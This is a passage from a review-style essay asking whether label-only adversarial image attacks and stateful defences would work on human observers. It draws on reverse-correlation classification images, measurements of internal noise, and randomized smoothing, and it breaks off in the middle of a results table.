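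Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search with the help of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It turns the photograph into a short list of numbers, and the search varies that list. Earlier attacks of this type sent the target network the rebuilt picture. They often stalled because rebuilding blurs fine detail, and the pictures that the autoencoder can produce may include none that is both close to the original and wrongly labelled. Khine and colleagues instead rebuild the picture twice, with and without the change to the list, and add only the difference to the original photograph. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the resulting perturbations were about a sixth the size of those from the best previous methods. The same autoencoder, trained only on ImageNet, also worked for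 photographs of places and faces.

Some of this knowledge, such as what the target category looks like, carries over to people more easily than the rest. Yuan and colleagues use a real photograph of the target category as a reference and move the original image in its general direction. On ImageNet, such a direction led to the target label about 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from photographs of other categories. With 30 reference photographs instead of one, their success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. An attacker of human perception can get the same kinds of photographs and use them without access to the observer.

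### Queries beside human trials

| What the count covers | Answers | Answers about each image |
|---|---|---|
| Typical successful attack on a commercial service, Liu and colleagues | About 20 labels | About 20 |
| Typical successful attack on ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues | 39 labels | 39 |
| Longest untargeted search on ImageNet, Xu and colleagues | 10,000 labels | 10,000 |
| Search for one image on which two networks disagree, Reznik and colleagues | Up to 11,000 candidates, each scored by both networks | – |
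| One person's judgements in the analysis, Reznik and colleagues | 168 | 1 |
| All 60 people in the analysis, Reznik and colleagues | 10,080 | 10 |
| All detection trials from 50 people, Guo and colleagues (2022) | About 138,000 | – |

One participant in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues gave more than 100 answers, and 100 are enough to defeat ResNet-50 on two-thirds of photographs. The trials collected by Guo and colleagues, about 2,760 per person, would together cover more than 13 searches of 10,000 queries each. If people answered as networks do, a laboratory could already run short label-only attacks on them, one photograph at a time. So the limited number of trials cannot alone explain why large perturbations, like those in the first rows of the earlier table, fail on people. It remains a good explanation for smaller perturbations, which defeat even ResNet-50 only after thousands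 of queries.

Human experiments also distribute trials differently from an attack, which would use all of one person's trials on a single photograph and choose each new version based on the person's last answer. Reznik and colleagues spread the judgements over 1,008 images to compare people with classifiers across many pictures. They did all the searching beforehand with the networks, in a space of only 130 numbers, and the networks returned probabilities where a person would have given a choice.

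### Targets that waver, remember or change

To defend networks against attack, some researchers have made the networks' answers less steady. These defences imitate human limitations only loosely, but they show how much an attack depends on steady answers from its target.

**Random responses.** One type of defence adds fresh random noise to every image before the network processes it, and another adds randomness afterwards. The first is closer to a human observer, because noise in the image changes the label mostly when the image is near a category boundary. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with each defence and succeeded on every image, after 29 and 20 queries on average. An earlier attack designed for uncertain targets took 603. But the perturbations were large, with L2 sizes of 28 and 29, or about 0.07 per value, and there is no matching figure for the undefended network. The results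 show that randomness alone does not stop an attacker who may make visible changes, but not how much it would protect against small changes, where theory predicts it would hinder an attacker most.

Short attacks have an advantage when some answers are wrong, because one wrong answer can ruin a bisection. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, a search of 20 queries has a 36% chance of containing no wrong answers, while a search of 100 queries has a chance of about 0.6%.

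**Memory.** Label-only attacks often send up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, 2026). A stateful defence detects them by comparing new queries with earlier ones. The best-known example, Blacklight, stores compact fingerprints of the images it receives and raises an alarm when a new image matches earlier ones too closely. Liu and colleagues used it to protect ViT-B-32, allowed 100 queries and counted any alarm as a failed attack.

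The defence cut the success rate of the strongest older attack from 35.5% of photographs to zero, raising its first alarm after two queries on average. It cut the new attack's success rate from 48% to 24.5%. Liu and colleagues then adapted the new attack so that its queries resembled one another less. The adapted version set off no alarms and succeeded on 43% of photographs, which shows that most of the protection had depended on attacks sending similar queries.

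An attacker who avoids obvious repetition escapes a fingerprint check entirely. This would work less well on a person, because any recent picture may influence the person's answers, even if it isn't a near-duplicate.

**Changing parameters.** None of these attacks was tested on a target whose parameters drifted during the search. Transfer between networks gives some idea of how much drift could weaken an attack in an extreme case, where a different network replaces the target after the search ends. In *Defense That Attacks*, images made on a standard DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of its larger relative DenseNet-201 from 74.8% to 8.5%, but cut that of the transformer ViT-B/16 only from 83.8% to 53.1%. An observer presumably changes less over an hour's session than either of these networks differs from DenseNet-121, so a finished perturbation should keep most of its effect.

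An unfinished search may be more vulnerable to drift in the network. If the boundary moves by more than the length of one of HopSkipJump's tiny probes, all the probes fall on one side and get the same answer, and the attacker has to find the boundary again. Larger probes would tolerate more drift but give a cruder estimate. Transfer results cannot show how fast a network would have to drift before this problem outweighed the other handicaps, so that would have to be tested directly.

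### Applying all the handicaps together

None of these studies combined a human-sized limit on queries with random answers, a memory that affects responses and drifting parameters. Testing these conditions separately could easily understate their joint effect, because countering one can make another worse. An attacker can repeat a question to overcome noise, but the target's memory of earlier repetitions affects its answers. Collecting more answers also helps against noise, but it gives the target more time to change.

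The experiment would be straightforward to run on networks. Researchers would take one standard and one robustly trained classifier and allow an attacker 168 labels per photograph, as many as one participant gave Reznik and colleagues. They would then switch on each of three handicaps, separately and in every combination:

- noise inside the network, adjusted until its answers to repeated images are as inconsistent as people's (the 30 repeated trials in each session of that experiment offer a way to set the level)
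- a trace of recent images that pulls the next answer towards or away from earlier ones, as far as it does in human observers
- small changes to the parameters after every few trials, at a rate matched to how much people change within a session

A fourth switch would control what the attacker knows beforehand. In one setting, the attacker could use everything researchers have learned from networks, including starting directions and surrogates similar in design to the target. In the other, the attacker would have only photographs and surrogates that resemble the target about as poorly as current networks resemble people. This degree of resemblance is the hardest condition to match, because nobody knows precisely how closely current networks resemble people.

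Two networks and four switches give 32 conditions. With 200 photographs per condition, the searches would take about 1.1 million queries, which is over a hundred times the number of judgements that Reznik and colleagues analysed but ordinary for a network. The researchers would also use gradients, averaged over many runs where the network is noisy, to find the smallest perturbation that reliably changes each answer. Comparing it with the smallest one the restricted attacker found would show how much restricted access inflates apparent robustness. Comparing it between the noisy and noiseless networks would show how much noise protects the network rather than just hiding its weakness.

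The results could then be compared with those of the same search on people. Suppose the fully handicapped standard network resists changes of 0.05 per value as well as people do. Human resistance at that size would then be no evidence of better representations, because a network known to be fragile shows the same resistance under the same conditions. If the standard network is still fooled by changes of a size that people resist, these handicaps are not enough to explain the difference, and the case for the representation explanation becomes much stronger. The robustly trained network would help with the cases in between by showing how much of a real but partial improvement in representation can still be detected with such limited access.

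## Reverse correlation: estimating what a person looks for from noisy images

HopSkipJump adds random changes to a picture, sorts them by the network's answers and averages them to find a direction in which to change the picture. Psychologists used nearly the same method on people, called reverse correlation, long before anyone attacked a neural network. They average random noise patterns according to the observer's responses, which produces an estimate of what the observer looks for, called a classification image. For a very simple kind of observer, this estimate is a gradient, and the experimenter gets it from button presses alone. Someone attacking human perception can therefore get an average gradient over many noisy pictures, but its usefulness depends on how far human vision departs from this simple case.

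### The experiment step by step

Take an observer who has to tell two faint patterns apart, A and B.

1. On each trial the experimenter picks A or B and adds a fresh pattern of random noise, z, in which every pixel value varies independently. The noise has to be strong enough to cause mistakes.
2. The observer answers "A" or "B".
3. After many trials, the experimenter sorts the noise patterns into four piles, according to which pattern the picture contained and which answer the observer gave.
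4. The experimenter averages each pile pixel by pixel and combines the four averages:

C = (z̄_AB − z̄_AA) + (z̄_BB − z̄_BA).

The first letter after each z̄ is the pattern in the picture, and the second is the observer's answer. The classification image C is bright where extra brightness made the observer more likely to answer "B", dark where it made "A" more likely, and close to zero where it made no difference.

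*Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) proved that this procedure recovers what a linear observer looks for. Like the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, a linear observer adds up weighted pixel values. It answers "B" if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights form the template, w, scaled here to length 1. Internal noise makes the total vary a little even when the picture stays the same.

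The averaging works for the same reason as in HopSkipJump: with Gaussian white noise, sorting the trials by answer shifts the average only along w. The expected average of every pile is therefore a multiple of w:

average of a pile = v · w, with v = ± α · φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p.

The sign is plus for the answer "B" and minus for "A". p is the share of trials with a given pattern that drew the answer in question. φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the curve's area to its left. α² is the share of the variation in the total that comes from the noise in the picture, and the rest comes from internal noise.

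If the observer is wrong on a quarter of the trials, v is 1.27α for the mistakes and 0.42α for the correct answers, so one mistake shifts the average three times as much as one correct answer. Ahumada had noticed in his first images that the mistakes gave clearer pictures. Internal noise makes C fainter but does not change its shape. If internal noise causes half of the variation in the total, the experimenter needs twice as many trials as without it.

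A linear observer's decision variable, the total it compares with the threshold, changes with each pixel value at a rate equal to that pixel's weight. The template w is therefore the gradient of the decision variable, and it is the same at every image. An attacker who knew w could change the answer with the smallest possible L2 perturbation by moving the image along w.

We can combine Ahumada's result with the error formula from query theory to calculate how good an estimate a long experiment could give. Suppose a linear observer gives 20,000 answers about full-size colour images, a quarter of them wrong, with internal noise causing half of the variation. The cosine between C and w is then about 0.19. A perturbation along C would have to be about five times as large as one along w, but far smaller than one in a random direction. At the pace of Reznik and colleagues' participants, the trials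 would take 33 hours, so a single volunteer could supply a useful gradient if people were linear.

### What experimenters have recovered from people

Ahumada made his first visual classification image in 1996, with himself as the observer, from 1,600 trials of a vernier task, in which the observer judges whether two side-by-side line segments are level. The left line was fixed, and the right line was either level with it or one pixel higher. An ideal observer would use only the right line, because the left one carries no information. Ahumada's classification image had weights on both sides and was more blurred than the optics of the eye would predict. He attributed this to uncertainty about position, because an observer who is not sure where the lines are has to compare them.

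In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns (2003) showed people unstructured white noise. The observers firmly believed that they saw a letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in the other. Since the pictures contained neither, any shape that appeared when the researchers sorted the noise by the observers' answers had to come from the observers. The researchers used it to draw the S and the smile that people had in mind. Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian (2004) did the same with depth in *Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation*. Two observers looked at 20,000 random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of dot patterns that give an impression of depth, and reported whether they saw a large plus sign that was never there.

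Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, reviews fifteen years in which the method spread through research on spatial vision, perceptual organization and visual search. The number of trials varies widely between studies. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* lists experiments on how people picture social categories, with trial counts from 390 to 20,000, and warns that only the most committed participants may tolerate the larger numbers. In medical imaging, *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* used 2,000 forced choices in each of 24 conditions.

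Researchers can also spread the work over many people. In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) had hundreds of observers rate just 480 noise images for faces and letters. Pooling is less useful to an attacker targeting one person, because people's templates differ. In *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, Skog, Meese and colleagues (2024) found that novices judging aerial photographs relied more on brightness than experts did. The experts were also less inclined to assume that light comes from above, which fits their training on British landscapes lit from the south.

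The classification images in these studies tend to show meaningful features, such as a letter, a smile or a pair of lines. These images are not enough to confirm the representation explanation's prediction that people are sensitive only to meaningful features, as the same experiment on networks shows.

### The same experiment on networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, took a small network that labels 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly and gave it a million 28 × 28 pixel images of white noise. They averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 are very easy to recognize as their digits. When given the ten averages as input, the network labelled all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled as a 2.

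Networks of this kind are easy to fool with a gradient attack, but their classification images can look as sensible as those from people. A recognizable classification image is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The directions that can fool the network may differ from one image to the next, so averaging over a million images would cancel them and keep what the images have in common.

Borji and Lin also used the averages as perturbations. They blended each digit with the average for a different one, using about 80% digit and 20% average, and the network gave the intended wrong label 21% of the time, against 10% by chance. This is a small effect for a million labels, although the same ten averages can be reused on any number of pictures. The targeted attack by Yuan and colleagues did far better against a standard network on small photographs, with smaller changes and only 5,000 queries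 per picture. The comparison is loose because the networks and pictures differ, but we would expect such a gap if searching around each picture separately matters more than the total number of queries.

Reverse correlation did not fully recover the weights of even a linear classifier. Borji and Lin tried the same procedure on logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. Comparing test digits with the average noise images identified 47.6% correctly, while using the classifier's actual weights identified 83.8%. Ahumada's proof covers an observer with two possible answers. With ten possible answers, each average mixes the weights of several competing digits, and the digits that noise seldom resembles have few images to average.

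That shortage becomes severe with more categories. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, Borji and Lin used a million noise images with some of the structure of photographs. The network ResNet-152 assigned no images to 564 of the categories, and DenseNet-201 assigned all million to just two. An attacker learns nothing about a category from noise images if the target never assigns any of them to it. In experiments with people, researchers avoid this problem by telling participants what to look for, or by adding the noise to a picture that already resembles it.

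### Why an average slope can mislead an attacker

Let P(x) be the probability that an observer answers "B" to the image x. For Gaussian noise added to a fixed pattern s, a standard result in statistics (Stein's lemma) gives

average of z · P(s + z) = (variance of the noise) × average of ∇P(s + z).

The left-hand side is, up to a constant, what an experimenter gets by sorting and averaging the noise. The right-hand side contains the slope of the observer's response, averaged over all the noisy pictures in the experiment. An attacker needs the slope at one picture, usually a clear, noise-free photograph. For a linear observer, the slope has the same direction at every picture, so the average works as well as the local value, but for a nonlinear observer the two may point in different directions.

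A classification image can be blank even when the observer's decision variable has a large gradient at some images. Suppose an observer looks for a stripe and does not care whether it is brighter or darker than its surroundings. If u is the stripe pattern and x is the image, the decision variable could be (u·x)², with the gradient 2(u·x)u. In pure noise, u·x is positive as often as it is negative, so the gradients cancel and the classification image stays blank however many trials the experimenter runs. In a picture that contains a bright stripe, the gradient is large, and an attacker who searched there would find it quickly.

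The first experiments showed that people are not linear observers. In the 1960s, Ahumada asked people to detect a tone in noise and measured which frequencies in the recordings correlated with their answers. The answers correlated with the energy in a very narrow band around the tone when it was present and in a wider band when it was absent. No single linear filter can produce both patterns. Later work with computer-generated sounds also found different weights with and without the tone. *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, by Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, gives a more general check for vision. It proves that a noisy linear observer's efficiency, meaning performance relative to the best possible observer, can be calculated from the classification image. In some tasks people do better than this calculation predicts, which means the image has missed something they use.

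Experimenters can look for part of what is missing by estimating how pairs of pixels jointly influence the answer, using methods covered in Murray's review. These methods would reveal an observer who responds to both bright and dark stripes. But an image of only 1,000 pixels has about 500,000 pairs, so the number of trials soon becomes the limit again.

Weaker noise would make the measurement more local, because all the noisy pictures would lie close to the one under attack. But weak noise on a clear photograph never changes a person's answer, so the experimenter has to start from an ambiguous picture, as HopSkipJump does. Many studies of faces similarly add noise to a blurred face. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, this cuts the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. The estimate applies only to that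 face and others close to it. In *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, each observer got a separate classification image for each of eight base faces, and the researchers checked whether each image was similar on another day and how closely it matched other people's. An attacker would also need a separate estimate for every picture, and could not reuse the answers as freely as Borji and Lin reused their ten averages.

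### Getting more from each answer

A classification image has one unknown weight per pixel, and most methods that reduce the number of trials needed assume that these weights are not independent. *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception*, which applies the method to sounds, assumes that neighbouring weights are similar. It fits the weights to predict the listener's answers while adding a penalty that grows with the differences between neighbours. Without the penalty, a model with so many weights would fit the random noise in its data and fail to predict answers to new sounds.

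Another assumption is that a few components are enough to describe the template. Mineault, Barthelme and Pack (2009), in *Improved Classification Images With Sparse Priors in a Smooth Basis*, combined the two ideas by building the template from a small number of smooth pieces. The conventional method typically takes several thousand trials. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* reports that an approach of this type can cut that number by up to 90% without losing accuracy.

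Estimates that favour smooth or simple templates make human experiments practical, but they can also hide weaknesses in human vision. If some intricate, meaningless-looking pattern could change what a person sees, such an estimate would remove most of that pattern and leave the researcher with the meaningful part of the template. Human vision may therefore look more sensible than it is.

Experimenters can also draw the noise from a smaller space. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) drew 150,000 random points in the feature spaces that computer-vision systems use, turned each point back into an image and asked online workers whether they saw an object such as a car. Workers earned 10 cents per 100 images, so judging every image once would cost about $150. The average of the "cars" looked like a car on a dark road under a lighter sky.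 Templates made this way also worked on real photographs. A television template built on a neural network's features reached an average precision of 23.8%, compared with 2.6% by chance. Workers in India seemed to imagine sports balls as red, the colour of a cricket ball, and Americans seemed to imagine them as brown or orange, so a template pooled across both groups would match neither very well.

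Borji and Lin tested how much such a space helps. When they generated noise from 250 numbers per image, fitted to the structure of real digits, the accuracy of their templates on digits rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. A similar change did not help with small colour photographs. They also trained an autoencoder just until its random outputs contained faint traces of digits, and about 100 of these images were then enough for a classification image. However, an average of digit-like images will look somewhat like a digit whatever the observer answers. Measuring the observer's contribution would require using the template to predict the same observer's answers to new images.

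In adaptive sampling, each answer determines what the observer sees next, whereas in the methods so far the experimenter chooses all the noise in advance. Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, for example, shows the observer the current picture and a random variation of it, and asks which looks more like a cat. The chosen picture becomes the current one for the next trial. If people choose each picture with a probability proportional to how well it fits the category, then in the long run each picture will appear as the current one in proportion to its fit. Because these choices are probabilistic, some inconsistency in the answers is part of the procedure.

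This produces a collection of typical cats. An attacker instead wants a picture that barely differs from a photograph of something else, and would have to reject every variation that exceeds the perturbation budget. Within a small budget, most pairs would look the same to the observer, so the choices would be nearly random. Adaptive sampling is also slow with one person, because each question depends on the previous answer.

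### Turning the estimate on the same observer

An experiment by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, seems to be the closest anyone has come to a full attack. They generated about 20,000 ambiguous digits near the category boundaries of several networks, and collected 116,715 usable answers from 246 people. Further training on these answers made the networks about 20 percentage points better at predicting what people would say. Training a separate copy on each person's roughly 500 answers added about 5 more points, and improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 people.

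Wei and colleagues then brought 18 new participants into the laboratory and fitted a separate network to each person's 500 answers. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they generated about 180 new digits that one person's network classified as, for example, a 3 and the other person's as a 7. The same participants returned to judge these images. The two members of a pair split between the two intended digits only about 3 percentage points more often than they had with the original images. When they did split, each person's answer matched their own network's about 12 percentage points more often.

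In one round of feedback, Wei and colleagues used a person's answers to design images that steered the same person. The effect on direction is hard to explain unless 500 answers captured something specific to that person. But the images were ambiguous and made from scratch, not altered versions of a picture that people already read correctly. There was no perturbation budget and no right answer to overturn, so the results don't show that this method can produce adversarial examples for a person. The estimate was also a network already trained on digits and then adjusted to the person, rather than a classification image. The researchers suggest feeding the new answers back into the networks and choosing each round of images to be as informative as possible, but they have not yet done so.

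None of these studies added a person's classification image to a clear photograph to test whether that person would misname it. Researchers could feasibly do this by blending a photograph with a picture from another category until the observer was unsure which category it showed, estimating the slope there within a space of about 100 smooth patterns, and adding the result to the original photograph at several fixed sizes. That would take about nine hours of trials per photograph, by the earlier estimate for answers that are right 55% of the time. As controls, the same observer would also have to judge perturbations of equal size made from random combinations of the patterns and from another person's classification image. If the observer's own image changed more answers than the random combinations did, that would be evidence of a real sensitivity. Comparing it with the other person's image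 would show whether an attacker has to collect answers from the intended victim.

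## Inconsistent answers: internal noise in human observers

People who see the same noisy picture twice often give two different answers. In a typical experiment, the task is hard enough that they are right about three times in four, and they repeat their own answer about as often. Pressing buttons at random would produce agreement half the time. Psychologists attribute the variation to internal noise. This noise means an attacker needs more answers, by a factor of 1/(2p − 1)² when each is right with probability p. Whether it also makes people harder to fool depends on where in the visual system it arises.

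### The double-pass method

To measure internal noise, the experimenter shows an observer a series of faint signals, each in a fresh pattern of visual noise, and then shows the same pictures again without saying so. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, for example, each block had 50 trials, and the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a different order. Because the pictures are identical, any difference between the two sets of answers must come from the observer.

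Agreement alone is not enough, because someone with an easy task agrees with themselves simply by being right both times. Burgess and Colborne (1988) showed how to combine agreement with accuracy. Their model adds two quantities to get the observer's decision variable:

D = E + I.

E comes from the picture and is the same on both passes, while I is internal noise and takes a new random value each time. The method estimates ρ = σ_I/σ_E, the ratio of I's standard deviation to E's. The two values of D for a repeated picture have a correlation of 1/(1 + ρ²), so a larger ratio means less agreement. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, give formulas for the accuracy and agreement that each ratio produces, and the experimenter searches for the ratio that best fits the data.

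Suppose an observer is right on 75% of trials and gives the same answer both times to 74 out of 100 repeated pictures. If all the variation were internal, the two answers to each picture would be independent and would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. With no internal variation, they would always agree. In the model, 74% agreement at this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which gives ρ = 1, meaning that internal noise moves the decision variable as much as the visible noise does.

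The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 100 pairs, which gives the agreement rate a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. A ratio of 0.75 would have produced 78% agreement and a ratio of 1.35 would have produced 70%, so one standard error either way covers ratios from about 0.7 to 1.4. Precise estimates therefore need many repeats. White and Burge (2024) had each of three observers judge depth in 10,000 different trials made from real scenes, and then judge all of them again.

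### Measured ratios

According to Lu and Dosher (1999), Burgess and Colborne needed internal noise of about 0.6 to 0.8 times the external noise to explain their data. Eckstein (1997) describes another test by Burgess, in which observers had unlimited time to say which of two images with the same noise pattern contained a signal. The shared noise should cancel out in the comparison, leaving only internal noise to cause errors. Sensitivity improved by a factor of only 1.63. In the model, that factor equals √(1 + 1/ρ²), where ρ is the ratio of internal to external noise. This gives a ρ of about 0.78, which agrees well with the double-pass result.

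Later measurements cover many more tasks and are generally higher. Across 419 estimates from 40 people, the ratio averaged 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The table gives averages for groups of observers.

| Task | Internal noise ÷ external noise |
|---|---|
| Detecting simple, static patterns of brightness | 0.8–0.9 |
| Judging moving dots | 1.0–1.7 |
| Judging details of natural scenes | 1.3–1.4 |
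| Detecting sounds | 1.4–1.8 |
| Judging depth from differences between the two eyes' images | 1.6–2.5 |

*How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the same method to reading, using a task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word.

These ratios can be used as ρ in the earlier formula for a search whose errors concentrate near the boundary, where ρ is the ratio of internal noise to how far a typical probe moves the image across the boundary. The number of probes grows by a factor of 1 + ρ², which is about 1.6 for a ratio of 0.75 and 2.8 for a ratio of 1.35. In a 100-dimensional search, the 52 error-free probes needed for a cosine of 0.5 become roughly 80 to 150. When the probes are clearly visible, internal noise increases the number needed much less than a high-dimensional search space does.

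Stronger probes cannot remove this problem. Burgess (1986), in *On Observer Internal Noise*, distinguishes a constant component of internal noise from an induced component, which grows in proportion to the noise on the screen and dominates once that noise is easy to see. Beyond that point, strengthening the probes increases the internal noise proportionally, so the ratio ρ stays the same. Weakening the probes raises ρ because the constant component does not shrink with them, and an attacker needs weak probes to measure a slope very close to one photograph.

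### Sensory noise, shifting criteria and lapses

The double-pass ratio combines everything that can change between two presentations. Some of that change is sensory, meaning that the observer's impression of the picture varies. According to *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, this impression varies partly with the phase of the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity in the brain that repeats about ten times a second.

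The observer's criterion, the threshold for answering "B", can also move. Someone who becomes more willing to say "B" will answer the same picture differently even if it looks the same. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated observers with constant sensitivity and a slowly drifting criterion. Standard measures underestimated their sensitivity because the drift looked like noise. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports a related pattern in people. In four of five conditions, participants with larger criterion shifts also showed larger drops in measured sensitivity.

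An attacker can do more about a drifting criterion than about sensory noise. The criterion changes little between neighbouring trials, so Vloeberghs and colleagues can reconstruct its drift from as few as 500 trials per participant by fitting all participants together. The attacker can also show two images side by side, ask which looks more like a cat, and swap their positions at random. A temporary preference for the left side then favours each image equally often.

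Lapses are trials on which the person looks away, stops paying attention or presses the wrong button. They cause errors even on easy pictures, so experimenters can detect them by including some easy pictures as checks. Reznik and colleagues included five such checks in each session and excluded 4 of 64 participants based on these checks, response times, repeated answers and long runs of the same button. Undetected lapses inflate the measured noise. If the observer in the worked example also guessed at random on 5% of trials, the estimated ratio would rise from 1 to about 1.1. An attacker who averages answers would need only about 11% more trials to make up for those lapses.

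Some of the randomness may come from how people choose their answers. Someone who thinks "A" is 70% likely to be correct could always answer "A", or could answer "A" 70% of the time, a strategy known as probability matching. If the impressions of two images differ by a tenth of the observer's noise, an observer who always picks the likelier answer is right about 52% of the time, while one who matches probabilities is right about 50.1% of the time. An attacker would need roughly 250 times as many answers from the second observer to rank the images.

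Murray and colleagues used the double-pass method to test whether observers match probabilities. Three practised observers judged the order of a dark and a light spot in noise, and their answers were more consistent than probability matching allows. The evidence from 22 inexperienced students was weaker, and the researchers leave open the possibility that beginners, who make up most online participants, match probabilities.

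### From a measured ratio to a number of repeats

An attacker often has to decide which of two nearly identical images lies closer to the category boundary. Let δ be the difference between their decision variables, measured in units of σ_E, the variation that the visible noise caused in the double-pass experiment. The two images contain no random noise of their own, so only internal noise can cause an error, and one answer ranks them correctly with probability

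p = Φ(δ/ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the attacker goes with the majority of n independent answers, 95% confidence requires about

n ≈ 4.25 · (ρ/δ)²

answers when δ is small. Halving the difference between the images quadruples the number of answers.

| Difference δ | One answer correct, ρ = 0.75 | Answers for 95% confidence | One answer correct, ρ = 1.35 | Answers for 95% confidence |
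|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 3 | 77% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 66% | about 25 | 59% | about 85 |
| 0.1 | 55% | about 240 | 53% | about 770 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 24,000 | 50.3% | about 77,000 |

At the pace of Reznik and colleagues' participants, 770 answers would take about an hour and a quarter, and 77,000 would take more than 125 hours. That is the time needed to settle a single comparison, and HopSkipJump makes many.

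The table probably overstates how many answers are needed for clear photographs. Its figures are based on as much internal noise as in the double-pass experiment, but the noise on the screen induced much of that internal noise, which would disappear if the screen noise were removed. Dependence between answers, however, raises the number needed, since the hundredth answer about the same pair carries less new information than the first.

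### Averaging recovers a hidden bias

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found a small bias that noise hid in individual answers but did not remove. They showed people two slightly different versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a given category. A perturbation designed on neural networks was expected to make people favor one version. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, the average preference for that version was about 4 to 6 percentage points above chance. At 6 points, an attacker would need about 185 answers to identify the preferred image with 95% confidence, and at 4 points about 420.

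Averaging over people can also recover a shared judgement. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, two people who saw the same ambiguous image agreed 81.3% of the time, while the majority answer of nine other people matched a person's answer about 86% of the time. For answers that participants marked as certain, the figure was about 93%. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from lasting differences between people rather than internal noise, and an attacker targeting one person can't see those differences in a group average.

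In a simple model, noise that enters only just before the decision can conceal a weakness but not remove it. Let g(x) be the observer's decision variable for image x without noise, with the boundary at g(x) = 0. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_I, the probability of answering "B" is Φ(g(x)/σ_I), which equals one half exactly where g(x) = 0, however large σ_I is. The smallest perturbation that changes the majority answer is therefore the same for a noisy observer as for a noiseless one, although the attacker needs more trials to find it. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) describes attacks on randomized defences that recover usable gradients by averaging over the randomness, and the same reasoning lies behind them.

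### When noise can protect

Noise that enters earlier can move the boundary. If the visual system adds noise z to the image before processing it, each answer depends on g(x + z), and the majority answer depends on g throughout the neighbourhood of x. A gradient attack on a network may find a thin region of wrong answers next to a photograph. If that region fills only a small part of the neighbourhood, most noisy versions of the image fall outside it and the majority answer stays correct.

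Randomized smoothing turns this into a guarantee for networks. If a network gives the same label with probability p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, no perturbation with an L2 size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the majority label. The guarantee is small for full-size images. With σ = 0.25, which looks like heavy grain, and p = 0.9, it covers perturbations up to an L2 size of 0.32, or less than 0.001 per pixel value when spread evenly. Actual robustness can exceed the guarantee, but pixel-level noise is not enough to prove that a person would resist changes of 0.01 or more per pixel value.

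Neurons in the brain are noisy, and researchers have imitated this by adding randomness to the early stages of artificial networks. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* examines networks whose first stage copies the filters and variability of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. Small perturbations shifted the activity so little, compared with its random variation, that a linear classifier had trouble telling attacked images from clean ones, though it did better as the perturbations grew. More noise hid larger perturbations but also made the activity for different categories overlap, which lowered accuracy on clean images.

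The same researchers built a speech-recognition network that added noise after a simulated inner ear. They trained it with the noise on and attacked it with the noise off, so nothing random remained to confuse the attacker. The network was still considerably more robust than one trained without noise, because training with noise had made the later layers rely less on fragile features. Turning the noise back on increased robustness further. This is the best evidence that noise can protect a system as well as conceal its weaknesses, although it comes from a network trained on speech.

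The benefit in vision depends on the strength of the attack. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, found that the original tests of the V1-like design had used attacks at a sixteenth of the usual strength. At the usual strength of 8/255, projected gradient descent reduced its accuracy on small photographs in ten categories to 9.5%, slightly below random guessing, while an adversarially trained network kept 31.5%. Replacing the V1 filters with wavelets, a standard set of mathematical filters, and adding plain Gaussian noise raised accuracy under attack from 9.5% to 24%, so copying the details of monkey neurons was unnecessary. Without the noise, accuracy under attack was close to zero, but adding it cut accuracy on clean images from 76% to 51%.

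The results also show that noise can hide a network's vulnerability. Without noise, projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, both reduced the wavelet network's accuracy to almost zero. With noise, its accuracy was 41% under AutoAttack but only 24% under projected gradient descent, so an evaluator who ran only AutoAttack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

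In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of noise in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They recorded how attacks shifted the activity in one layer, added random noise that varied most in the same directions, and retrained the later layers to handle the noise. The attacks described below could change each pixel value by up to 0.16.

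| Noise in the layer | Accuracy under a gradient attack | Accuracy under an attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% |
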